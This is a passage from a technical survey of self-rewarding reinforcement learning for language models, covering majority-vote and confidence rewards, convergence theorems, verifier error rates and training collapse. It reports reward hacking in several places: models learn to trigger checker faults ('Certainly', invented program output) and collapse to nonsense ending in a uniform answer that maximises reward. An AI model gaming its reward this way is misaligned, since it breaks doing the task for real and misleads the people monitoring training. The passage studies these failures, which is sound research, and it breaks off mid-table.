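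$$1-p_{k+1}\approx\big[\,1-\eta_k\,(1-e^{-1/\beta})\,\big]\,(1-p_k)$$

The theorem's rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$ therefore requires full updates ($\eta_k = 1$). With $\beta = 1$, full updates leave 37% of the remainder each round, while steps a tenth of that size leave 94%. Even with full updates, the loop only approaches this rate. In the 60% example, the remainder shrinks to 49%, 42% and 39% of its previous size in the three successive rounds.

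The stronger assumption may not hold in practice. In the simplest model of a policy, with one adjustable number per answer and plain gradient updates at a fixed learning rate, the updates shrink faster than the majority answer's remaining distance from 100% probability. The majority answer's probability still converges to 100%, but going from 99% to 99.9% takes about ten times as many steps as going from 90% to 99%. With geometric convergence, both would take about the same number of steps.

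In He and colleagues' own check, convergence looks closer to geometric. They trained a model separately on each of four mathematics problems, with 1,024 samples per step so that chance hardly affected the vote. The majority answer never changed, and its share of the samples rose from 7–15% to 98.5–99.8% in 50 steps. Over the last 30 steps, the share of other answers fell by a third to a half every five steps on average. The rise in agreement would look the same whether or not the majority answer was correct.

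The theorem assumes a stable majority, which is less safe with the small groups of samples that most training uses. If two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, a vote among nine samples picks the less likely one about 27% of the time. A few such votes early on could make that answer the more likely one, and the loop would then reinforce it. He et al. consider eight samples reasonably stable in practice. The theorem also treats each question separately, although real training changes parameters that all questions share.

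In a more extreme test, He and colleagues trained repeatedly on one set of votes on 1,024 prompts, without sampling new answers. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum of 1.0, while accuracy on three mathematics competitions fell to zero. Training for so long on old samples can damage a model even when the labels are good, so wrong votes may not be the main cause. The test still shows that training can converge fully on the reward even as the model fails completely at the task.

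### Log-probability as the reward

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* analyses a loop whose reward is the log-probability of the answer under the current policy, $r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$. Putting this into the same update formula gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, a full update squares every probability and rescales them to sum to 1. The table compares this update with the vote on the same question, assuming the model has only one wording for each answer.

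| Full updates | Wrong answer, vote | Correct answer, vote | Wrong answer, log-probability | Correct answer, log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| 1 | 80% | 15% | 78% | 20% |
| 2 | 92% | 6% | 94% | 6% |
| 3 | 97% | 2% | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The log-probability reward starts a little more slowly and then speeds up, because the rewards themselves move further apart as the policy sharpens.

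The two rewards can also favour different answers, since a vote counts final answers while log-probability scores whole texts. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 9 packs of pens, and a model can reach it through ten wordings, each with a probability of 6%. The model can also reach 8 packs through one wording with a probability of 40%. The vote favours 9, which has a total probability of 60%, but the log-probability reward is highest for the text that ends in 8.

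The central quantity in the paper is the *policy condition number*, which is the coverage coefficient computed for the policy in round $t$:

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^\star(x)\mid x)}\right], \qquad y_t^\star(x)=\arg\max_y \pi_t(y\mid x)$$

A policy that gives its favourite answer 60% of the time on every prompt has a condition number of 1.67. If it gives its favourite 50% of the time on half the prompts and 1% of the time on the rest, the condition number rises to 51, almost all of it from the prompts where its favourite is least likely.

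The paper's first theorem limits what one round can achieve. For any method that uses $n$ samples, there is a hard case in which the failure rate is at least about $\sqrt{\kappa_0\log|\Pi|/n}$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models the method can choose from. Failure means the trained model's most likely answer has a probability of one half or less. In the hard case, most prompts are uninformative. On the few informative ones, many answers are almost equally likely and one is about twice as likely as the others, but no method can identify that answer from few samples.

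The proof establishes a slightly different result from the one stated in the theorem. The theorem defines success as high probability on the trained model's most probable response, while the proof uses the original model's most probable response, as Huang and colleagues do. A method that put all its probability on one arbitrary sentence would always succeed by the theorem's measure, but would almost always fail on the informative prompts by the measure in the proof.

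The main theorem covers $T$ rounds with $n$ examples in each. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it bounds the failure rate as follows:

$$\Pr_{x}\big[\pi_T(y_T^\star(x)\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{a+b_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt n}, \qquad a=\frac{1}{\sqrt c}, \qquad b_T=\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the favourite and the runner-up, and $c$ is the smallest probability the policy ever gives its favourite. Using four times as many examples per round halves the bound, because of the factor $1/\sqrt n$. The starting model appears only in the term $b_T$, which shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows.

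The paper concludes that self-rewarding works because the starting model stops mattering after several rounds. A poor starting model would probably fail in a single round, but over several rounds the loop first stabilises the model, which then learns efficiently. The paper also describes this as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases.

### Whether more rounds overcome a poor start

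The theorem does not support that conclusion, because of how the paper defines $c$. In the version dated February 2026, $c$ is the minimum over all prompts and all rounds from 0 to $T$. Round 0 is the starting model, so the starting model already gives its favourite a probability of at least $c$ on every prompt. Therefore $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$, and the term that depends on the starting model is never larger than the other term, even after one round.

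For example, suppose the starting model's favourite has a probability of 1% on every prompt, so $\kappa_0 = 100$. Then $c$ is at most 0.01. With $c = 0.01$ and $n = 10{,}000$, and ignoring $\gamma$ and $\delta$, the bound is 0.20 after one round, 0.13 after two, 0.11 after three and 0.10 after any number of further rounds. Extra rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. A very poor starting model makes $c$ small, which raises the term that extra rounds don't remove.

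The same problem affects the paper's estimate of how many rounds a model needs to escape its starting point, which is proportional to $\log(c\,\kappa_0)$. Since $c\,\kappa_0$ is at most 1, this logarithm is zero or negative, and the formula implies that no rounds are needed. The appendix proof also describes the condition number as shrinking towards a stable value, but that value is larger than $1+1/c$, so the condition number starts below it and would have to grow to reach it.

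Leaving round 0 out of the minimum would not be enough to repair the argument, because the proof would then have to show that the policy becomes confident after the first round, which is what the theorem was supposed to prove.

The bound is also very loose for long answers. If each token of the favourite text has a probability of 90%, a text of 100 tokens has a probability of about 0.003%. With the 3,964 pairs from the first round of Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the factor $1/\sqrt{nc}$ is about 3. Unless the margin $\gamma$ is large, the theorem's upper limit on a probability is then above 1 and therefore uninformative.

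A more basic objection is that success is not measured against any outside standard. A policy that answers every prompt with the same sentence has a failure rate of zero. One step of the proof implies that successful rounds preserve the starting model's mistakes. It bounds the chance that the new policy gives low probability to the previous policy's most likely response. If the new policy gives that response more than half the probability, it must be the new policy's most likely response too. So if every round succeeds on a prompt, the final model's most likely response is the same as the starting model's. If that response was wrong, the final model gives the wrong answer almost every time.

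The paper also cites experiments, including Yuan and colleagues', as evidence that performance rises quickly and then levels off, as exponential decay would predict. But Yuan and colleagues ran only two rounds, too few to show a plateau, and the win rate rose by about the same amount in both.

### Convergence with outside labels

A third result covers SAIL (Self-Improving Alignment), a training loop that is only partly self-contained. The policy keeps producing new pairs of answers, so the training data change with it, but it does not supply its own reward. Preference annotations mark the better answer in each pair. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies whether this loop reaches the best value of its training objective.

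Without an extra penalty, they could guarantee a well-shaped objective only close to the starting parameters. There it is like a single smooth hill (mathematically, it is strongly concave), so that following the slope upwards leads to the top. Their proof requires the distance from the start, multiplied by $\beta$, to stay below about 0.174. They therefore subtract a *reverse-KL penalty*:

$$J_\gamma(\theta)=J(\theta)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]$$

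Here $J$ is the original objective and $\gamma$ is the strength of the penalty, not the margin from the previous theorem. The two policies are in the opposite order from that in the KL penalty used so far. The usual penalty averages over the trained policy's answers, so an answer that policy almost never gives hardly counts. Reversing the order makes the penalty average over the reference policy's answers, so it grows without limit as the trained policy's probability of giving any one of them approaches zero.

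Applying both penalties to the earlier voting example, a case Wu and colleagues do not study, shows how much the order can matter. With a fixed reference and a strength of 0.04, the usual penalty leaves all answers other than the wrong favourite with a combined probability of about one in 100 billion. The reversed penalty leaves them with 1.6%, including 1.2% for the correct answer. The wrong answer is still the most likely, but the correct one stays common enough for later training to find it.

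Wu and colleagues prove that, with a strong enough penalty, training converges to the best value of the penalised objective within a bounded set of parameters. The number of samples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of that value grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon$. The proof makes the demanding assumptions that the policy has a simple form, equivalent to training only the last layer of a language model, and that every direction of change in the parameters noticeably affects the answers. The stated bound also shrinks with training only if the objective's steepest curvature is less than about 1.6 times its gentlest. Standard theory for functions of this shape suggests that a better proof could drop this last restriction.

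The penalty also seems to help in practice. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in a public dataset. When they trained only the last layer of Llama 3 8B, the win rate was 5% with plain SAIL and up to 13% with the penalty. With a more common form of fine-tuning, the penalty raised it from 23% to 34%. But the theorem guarantees only that the policy fits the annotations, so if the annotators prefer long answers, the loop converges to long answers.

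### Whether the results apply to written judgments

None of these theorems covers written judgments. The vote theorem applies only when the reward always goes to the most common answer, and the log-probability theorem applies only when the reward increases with the answer's probability. A written score may not meet either condition.

The update formula itself does carry over, because it works for any reward. If each round makes a full update and then resets the reference, the policy after $k$ rounds is

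$$\pi_k(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} r_j(x,y)\right)$$

Only the total of an answer's scores over the rounds matters. If the judge's scores stay the same, the policy converges to the answer the judge scores highest, even if the policy rarely gave that answer at the start.

In the pen example from the first section, the judge gave 5 points to the tidy wrong answer and 4 to the terse correct one. If all four answers start at 25% and $\beta = 1$, the wrong answer rises to 70%, 88% and 95% over three rounds. If those two scores were swapped, the correct answer would rise instead. It would overtake the wrong one after five rounds even if it started at 1% and the wrong one at 97%. A majority vote would almost never overcome such a gap. In practice, though, the model has to sample the correct answer before the judge can reward it, and at 1% it appears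 among four samples only about 4% of the time.

Training changes a self-judge along with the policy, so the judge's scores change too. A theorem for this case would need to describe how each update alters the scores, which neither He and colleagues nor *Why Self-Rewarding Works* models. The 8B and 72B judges discussed earlier agreed with their reference labels about as often after three or four rounds as before, so treating the judge as fixed may be a fair approximation over a few rounds. The approximation would be poor for the judge that drifted towards giving almost every answer full marks. When all the scores are nearly equal, the exponent in the formula grows by the same amount for every answer, and the policy stops changing whether or not its answers are good.

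## Random error, one-sided error and error tied to confidence

The number of errors in a judge's scores matters less than which answers the errors favour. Random errors partly cancel over many answers, so they mostly slow training down. Errors that favour one kind of answer do not cancel, and training makes those answers more common. In self-rewarding training, errors can also increase with the policy's confidence, so that the wrong answers it repeats most often receive the most undeserved reward.

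Suppose two answers differ in true quality by 0.5 points, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of 1.41, and the worse answer gets the higher score 36% of the time. If the judge scores each answer three times and training uses the averages, this falls to 27%, and with 100 scores per answer it almost never happens.

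Now suppose the judge also gives the worse answer an extra 0.7 points every time, perhaps because it is longer. On average the worse answer now scores 0.2 points higher. It wins 56% of the time with one reading each, 60% with three and 92% with 100. Averaging more readings makes the result worse because it reduces the random errors that sometimes let the better answer win.

Errors can also be partly shared, which makes averaging less useful than it looks. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured the errors of an automatic answer checker on groups of eight answers to the same question, and found a correlation of 0.53 within groups. With correlation $\rho$, $n$ observations carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

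$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Eight answers therefore count as 1.7 independent answers, and no number of answers would count as more than 1.9. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) caution that the difficulty of the question, which all the answers share, may explain part of this correlation. If the errors in a judge's repeated readings of one answer were equally correlated, the three readings that Yuan and colleagues averaged would count as about 1.5 independent readings.

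### Yes-or-no rewards with fixed error rates

Many methods give a reward of either 1 or 0. Write $r^\star$ for the ground-truth reward and $r$ for the reward the judge gives. The judge accepts a wrong answer with probability FPR (the false-positive rate) and a correct one with probability TPR (the true-positive rate). The expected reward is then FPR when $r^\star=0$ and TPR when $r^\star=1$, and one formula covers both cases:

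$$\mathbb{E}[\,r\mid r^\star\,]=\mathrm{FPR}+(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,r^\star$$

The first term is the same for every answer, so it drops out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. This leaves the ground-truth reward multiplied by Youden's index, $J=\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}$. A perfect judge has $J=1$. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has $J=0$, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative $J$.

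For example, a judge that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones has $J=0.8-0.3=0.5$. If half the policy's answers are correct, the average reward is 0.55. Correct answers score 0.25 above this on average, and wrong ones score 0.25 below. With a perfect judge, both differences would be 0.5.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a theory of GRPO training on this result. In the simplest case, with one right and one wrong answer, the probability $w$ of the wrong answer changes as follows:

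$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of change. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, however noisy the judge. If it is zero, nothing changes systematically, and if it is negative, correct answers disappear. Rad and colleagues summarise this as noise changing the rate of learning but not its eventual outcome.

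They tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with random errors added to the results of program tests. The model solved about 12.8% of validation problems before training. The table gives its accuracy after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs.

| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
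| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning reverses close to where the theory predicts. The evidence that noise leaves the final outcome unchanged is weaker, because the runs with noisier rewards were still behind when training ended.

A KL penalty can also make the loss permanent. With a fixed reference policy, the update formula from the previous section multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{J/\beta}$. If those odds start at one to one and $\beta=0.5$, the policy reaches 88% correct with a perfect judge but only 73% with a judge that has $J=0.5$, and longer training does not close the gap. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for GRPO. With a weak penalty, the policy would reach almost 100% with either judge.

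The two rows with $J=0.3$ show that false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their result on the last stage of training, but that result implies the opposite, because wrong answers disappear faster at the end if the judge never rejects a correct one. The factor $\sigma$ in their equation explains the difference better. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, it makes learning about 2.3 times as fast with the false negatives as with the false positives. Most answers are wrong at that point, so a judge that accepts 70% of the wrong ones gives most of its rewards to them. A judge that misses 70% of the correct answers but accepts no wrong ones gives few rewards, all to correct answers. Above 50% accuracy, learning is faster with the false positives.

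### How much error training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers to the same question. With 20% of groups reversed, the model scored within one point of a model trained on correct results. With 30% reversed, it scored about two points lower, and at 40% and above its score fell substantially. Because there were few runs, the true losses could be larger, up to about three points at the 20% rate.

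Errors did more harm when they reversed the rewards of individual answers than when they reversed those of a whole group. At an error rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864 with individual reversals and 0.891 with whole-group reversals, compared with 0.900 with correct tests. This is probably because GRPO gives extra weight to a reward that differs from the rest of its group. In a group of eight correct answers, reversing every reward has no effect, while reversing one gives that answer an advantage of −2.65.

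Other models tolerate much less error. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Llama 3.1 8B collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, although $J$ was still 0.4. In another study, random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. The sign of $J$ therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a particular model will learn.

All these errors were random, so a question that received a wrong reward in one round could receive a correct one in the next, but a wrong answer key repeats its error every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this case by using wrong answers from the model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as labels. They first removed the 16.4% of "wrong" labels in an existing set that turned out to be correct or could not be ruled out as correct. Training on the rest gave accuracy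 8–10% lower than training on correct labels, and no better than rewarding only the format of the answer. Given several attempts per problem, the trained model also solved fewer problems than it had before training.

Zhu and Kang attribute the damage to a loop of confirmation bias. The wrong labels were answers the model already tended to give, so it could earn reward without finding better reasoning. Methods that correct for random errors did not help. With half the labels wrong, accuracy on one benchmark was still more than three points lower with the best of these methods than with training on correct labels.

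When some of a dataset's labels are wrong, $J$ varies between questions. It is 1 on a question with a correct label, but negative on a mislabelled question, because the checker rejects every correct answer and accepts one wrong answer. The average $J$ can therefore be well above zero while training makes the model worse on every mislabelled question.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

A checker's error rate can also change during training even when the checker stays the same. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums with decimal numbers, adding particular faults to a correct checker. One version also accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to start with it and then usually did the sum correctly. When the word was "python", the model learned to write program code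 followed by an invented result. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 85.6% with the correct checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

The damage depended on how common the rewarded habit was at the start, and on whether answers with that habit tended to be right. The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the damage. A checker that accepted answers close to the correct number had a false-positive rate of nearly 1 by about step 50. After that, almost every answer earned the same reward and learning stalled. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept near misses only on one side of the correct number, it started with fewer errors, but the trained models did worse.

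False negatives were much less harmful in these experiments. In an extreme case, a checker rejected all correct answers written in English, so at first almost nothing earned a reward. The Qwen model still learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. When a checker wrongly withholds reward, training can often lead the policy to correct answers that the checker accepts, but the reward signal does not discourage answers that are wrongly rewarded.

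*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied a public set of program tests that accepts some wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi report that these false positives inflated the training reward but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged, and that they did not become more common over 800 steps. The policy apparently could not learn to exploit the faulty tests.

The training record alone doesn't distinguish harmless false positives from harmful ones. Suppose the share of answers accepted rises from 50% to 60%, while the share of those that are wrong rises from 20% to 40%. The reward rises, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 40% to 36%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training has this effect. They also prove that no monitor can detect accepted errors from the prompts, answers and rewards alone, because the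 record would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. A monitor therefore needs separate information about which answers are right.

### Why a majority vote has no fixed error rate

With a frozen checker, only the policy's answers change. With a majority-vote reward, the rule for accepting them changes too.

The earlier example of 100 questions shows how far this departs from the theory. The policy's most likely answer was correct on 60 questions, where it had a probability of 50%. It was wrong on the other 40, where it had a probability of 40% and the correct answer had 30%. If the vote always picks the most likely answer, it accepts 71% of all correct answers and 28% of all wrong ones, so $J$ is 0.44 overall. If these error rates stayed fixed, accuracy would climb to 100%.

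Accuracy instead stops at 60%. On the first 60 questions, the vote makes no errors and $J$ is 1. On the other 40, it accepts none of the correct answers and 57% of the wrong ones, so $J$ is −0.57 and training moves the policy toward wrong answers. By the end, the policy always gives the same answer to a given question, and the vote accepts it. The true-positive and false-positive rates are then both 100%, so $J$ is zero and learning stops with 40 questions wrong.

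Early in training, the vote can give mostly correct rewards even when it usually picks a wrong answer. Gupta and Joshi report that at the start of Zuo and colleagues' training, 37% of the majority answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. For example, if eight samples give seven different wrong answers, one of them twice, the vote wrongly rewards two samples and rightly rejects six. As the policy gives the most common wrong answer more often, more of its samples are wrongly rewarded.

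Written self-judgments can drift as well, since training changes the judge's parameters. The judge in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* drifted towards giving full marks, and so came to resemble a yes-or-no judge whose $J$ approaches zero. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that error rates may shift when the policy and the judge change together. Their equation still gives the direction of learning at each moment, but a positive $J$ at the start no longer guarantees a good result.

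### Measuring noise, coupling and skew

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, describe self-reward errors with three measures. The first is the amount of *noise*, the average distance between the reward $r_i$ and the ground-truth reward $r_i^\star$ over a group of $G$ answers:

$$\text{noise}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|\,r_i-r_i^\star\,|$$

The second is *coupling*. It compares the reward used in training with $\tilde r_i$, the reward the policy would assign from its own answers alone:

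$$\text{coupling}=1-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|\,r_i-\tilde r_i\,|$$

The third is *skew*, which indicates whether the errors lean towards rewarding wrong answers or towards failing to reward correct ones. Let FN be the total reward missing from correct answers, FP the total undeserved reward for wrong answers, and $s$ the share of answers that are correct:

$$\text{skew}=\frac{\mathrm{FN}}{\mathrm{FP}}-\frac{s}{1-s}$$

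If errors are equally common among correct and wrong answers, the two fractions are equal and the skew is zero. A negative skew means wrong answers get too much reward.

Suppose the policy gives eight answers to a question. Five are the same wrong answer, two are correct, and one is a different wrong answer. The table compares the majority-vote reward with a *frequency reward*, which equals the fraction of the group that gave the same answer, and shows the advantages GRPO would calculate from each.

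| Answer | Samples | Ground-truth reward | Vote reward | Vote advantage | Frequency reward | Frequency advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong favourite | 5 | 0 | 1 | +0.77 | 0.625 | +0.76 |
| Correct | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | 0.25 | −1.07 |
| Other wrong answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1.29 | 0.125 | −1.68 |

The vote gives seven of the eight answers the wrong reward, so its noise is 0.875. The noise of the frequency reward is 0.594, about a third lower. But GRPO rescales the rewards, which removes much of the difference. With the frequency reward, the push against the correct answer is only about a sixth weaker than with the vote, and the push towards the wrong favourite is almost the same. Training with the frequency reward did no better than training with the vote, reaching 56.9% accuracy on Tan and colleagues' arithmetic test compared with 57.4%.

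Both rewards have a coupling of 1 on every question because they come entirely from the policy's own answers. An answer key would also have a coupling of 1 on a group where the vote is right and every reward agrees, so a high value is not bad in itself. On the group in the table, an answer key would have a coupling of only 0.125. Tan and colleagues therefore measure coupling separately for right and wrong majorities, and only high coupling on wrong majorities signals a problem.

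The vote in this example rewards five wrong answers, but its skew is 2/5 minus 2/6, or +0.07, which misleadingly suggests a slight lean towards too little reward. The skew is positive because the vote is wrong about both correct answers but only about five of the six wrong ones. On a question where the majority is correct, the vote makes no errors, and the ratio of FN to FP is undefined.

The lean appears only across many questions. If we add a second group with six identical correct answers and two wrong ones, the vote makes no errors there, so the total is still two false negatives and five false positives. Together the groups contain eight correct and eight wrong answers, so evenly spread errors would give a ratio of false negatives to false positives of 1. The actual ratio is 0.4, so the skew is now 0.4 minus 1, or −0.6. It is negative because most correct answers belong to groups with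 a correct majority, where the vote marks them correct, while many wrong answers belong to groups where the vote marks them correct too.

### The effect of each kind of error on training

To separate the three effects, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 375,000 generated arithmetic problems, with one to three operations on numbers of two to six digits. They started with ground-truth rewards and deliberately added errors. They raised the noise by reversing rewards at random, changed the skew by reversing rewards for right and wrong answers at different rates, and raised the coupling by tying rewards to the policy's current answers.

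More noise slowed learning and lowered the accuracy reached, and enough noise caused collapse. At the same noise level, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones. Stronger coupling to the policy's confidence helped on questions where the majority was right and hurt where it was wrong. It also made the rewards unstable, because the policy's confidence and correctness varied a lot between questions. Errors that depended on the policy did substantially more harm than the same amount of error that did not.

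Tan and colleagues attribute the second result to the direction of the updates. Missing rewards for correct answers weaken the push in the right direction, while rewards for wrong answers add a push in a different one. Part of the difference may also come from holding the total noise constant. Suppose 80% of answers are correct and 15 in every 100 receive the wrong reward. If all the errors fall on correct answers, the judge rejects 19% of them and $J$ is 0.81. If they all fall on wrong answers, it accepts 75% of those and $J$ is only 0.25. At the model's starting accuracy of 41.5%, $J$ is slightly higher when the errors fall on wrong answers, so holding the total noise constant could explain a lower final accuracy but not a slower start.

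A second experiment avoids this problem by starting from the errors that self-reward actually makes. Tan and colleagues trained the model with the majority-vote reward, using the answer key to correct some of the reward's errors.

| Errors corrected during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of false positives | 66.6% |
| 30% of false positives | 75.4% |
| 50% of false positives | 83.1% |
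| All false positives | 96.0% |
| All false negatives | 74.8% |

Removing 30% of the undeserved rewards helped about as much as adding every missing one. The group of eight shows why. Removing the reward from the five wrong answers leaves all eight with a reward of 0, so the question has no effect on training. If the two correct answers are given their missing reward instead, the five wrong ones still have a reward of 1, and training makes the wrong answer more likely too. Removing every undeserved reward therefore has the same effect as skipping the questions on which the vote is wrong. The resulting accuracy suggests that the model could learn nearly all of this arithmetic from questions where its majority answer was already correct, as long as the other questions didn't reinforce its mistakes.

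Written self-judgments were less coupled to the policy overall than votes were, although the coupling could stay high on wrong answers. But they raised accuracy on the arithmetic test only from 41.5% to 48.3%, compared with 57.4% for the vote. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition mathematics, they lowered average accuracy from 25.7% to 13.4%, while the vote raised it to 33.0%. A judge less tied to the policy can still be a worse judge, so Tan and colleagues' method, RLER, combines the votes of several policies instead of having one policy grade itself.

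## Early gains and later collapse in long training runs

When a language model trains for hundreds of steps on its own majority votes or confidence, its accuracy usually rises at first and then falls, sometimes to almost zero. The early rise can be as large as the rise from training on correct answers. The training reward keeps rising through both stages, so it can't be used to detect the fall.

He and colleagues therefore also track *reward accuracy*, the share of sampled answers whose reward equals the ground-truth reward. They measure held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on problems outside the training set, and entropy, which, as before, is uncertainty about the next token. In reward hacking, training reward rises while reward accuracy and held-out accuracy fall. Collapse is the late stage, when the model gives only a few different answers or degenerate text. Entropy doesn't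 reliably indicate collapse, because it falls in some collapsing runs and rises in others.

Early in training, reward accuracy can be high even when most majority answers are wrong. Once the model gives the same answer every time it attempts a problem, however, reward accuracy equals its accuracy on the training problems. A value near zero then means that almost all of these repeated answers are wrong.

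### Majority votes on three sets of problems

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the majority-vote reward on three sets of mathematics problems: 12,000 from the MATH collection, 919 from past years of AIME (an American school competition), and DAPO, a harder set of 17,398. Each training step used 16 problems, with 32 answers per problem, and a weak KL penalty. They tested on three competitions outside the training data.

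On MATH and AIME, the self-rewarded model did about as well as one trained with ground-truth rewards. On DAPO, it kept up at first but peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got worse, while the model with ground-truth rewards kept improving. At its peak, self-rewarding training had roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on all three training sets. On DAPO, that peak accuracy was 75% of the final accuracy with ground-truth rewards.

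At 16 problems per step, one pass through DAPO takes about 1,090 steps. The peak therefore came when the model had seen only 37–55% of the problems, each once, so repetition cannot explain the decline. On MATH, the collapse came only after more than two passes.

The collapse was abrupt, with test accuracy dropping just as the training reward and the distance from the original model jumped. After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered every problem with a few unrelated words followed by the final answer 1. This earned the highest possible reward because all 32 samples agreed. The reward depends only on the final answer, so the text before it could turn into nonsense without lowering the reward, and its entropy rose.

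The simplest remedy is to stop training before performance collapses. Performance peaked at about the same step on every test, and Shafayat and colleagues could locate the peak with 1% of the DAPO dataset, about 174 problems with known answers. This takes a small amount of external supervision, but they could not have located the peak from the training reward.

The researchers also tried using the original model's majority answers as fixed labels. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as with votes from the current policy. Many of the fixed labels were presumably wrong, so wrong labels alone don't explain the collapse. This approach may have a drawback, though. On a different model, Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as current votes but produced a much smaller update in the right direction.

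Training on only the easiest third of DAPO also prevented collapse for three passes. The researchers chose these problems by how often the original model solved them, which requires an answer key, or by how often its answers agreed with each other, which doesn't. Both versions came close to the accuracy of ground-truth training on the whole set. But three passes through a third of the problems take no more steps than one pass through all of them. The training reward also quickly settled at around 0.9, which left the model little to learn or exploit. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might still end in collapse.

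### Five self-rewards and four training settings

He and colleagues tested whether a different reward or better settings could prevent the decline. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 DAPO problems, with 64 problems per step, eight answers per problem and no KL penalty. Early on, the model trained with the majority-vote reward matched or beat the one trained with ground-truth rewards on three competition tests. Later, its training reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell. Its entropy fell faster than with ground-truth rewards, unlike in the run that ended in random words.

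They then varied four settings one at a time. The table gives the results for the majority-vote reward.

| Setting | Effect on the run |
|---|---|
| Sampling temperature (higher values make unlikely tokens more common) | 0.6 and 0.8 made the votes unstable; 1.2 delayed the decline but lowered the peak; 1.0 was the best compromise |
| Mini-batch size (problems per update, out of each 64) | With 1, collapse within 20 steps; with 64, the most stable training |
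| KL penalty | A strength of 0.005 delayed collapse by about 40 steps and made training more erratic |
| Answers per problem | With 32, collapse within 180 steps; with 16, within 220; with 8 or fewer, stable for one full pass |

A small mini-batch is harmful because the model makes many updates from one set of answers, so the votes soon come from an outdated policy. The effect of the number of answers is more surprising, since a larger vote is statistically more reliable. But a larger vote more reliably identifies the policy's most likely answer, which may be wrong. With few samples, a different answer sometimes wins the vote, which slows the loop.

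Combining the most stable settings postponed collapse to around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. He and colleagues conclude that the timing depends on the model's prior, meaning how well its initial confidence matches correctness, "rather than engineering choices". Their results contradict this, because the settings moved the collapse from step 20 to around step 1,000. The results support the weaker claim that tuning usually delays collapse without preventing it.

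Self-certainty, which rewards token probabilities that are far from uniform, is an exception to this pattern. Mini-batch size and the number of answers had little effect on it. With a KL penalty, it was the only reward that did not eventually collapse, but it improved the model less than the others. Most of the tuning runs lasted a single pass, so they can't show that every method must eventually fail.

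### How the reward formulas shape the failure

The five rewards failed in different ways, largely because of how they treat length. Two of them use the same token probabilities but combine them differently. The probability reward multiplies them, while the one that He and colleagues call trajectory-level entropy averages their logarithms:

$$r_{\mathrm{prob}}=p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n, \qquad r_{\mathrm{traj}}=\frac{\log p_1+\log p_2+\cdots+\log p_n}{n}$$

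Here $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's $n$ tokens. The table shows both rewards for three invented answers.

| Answer | Probability reward | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|
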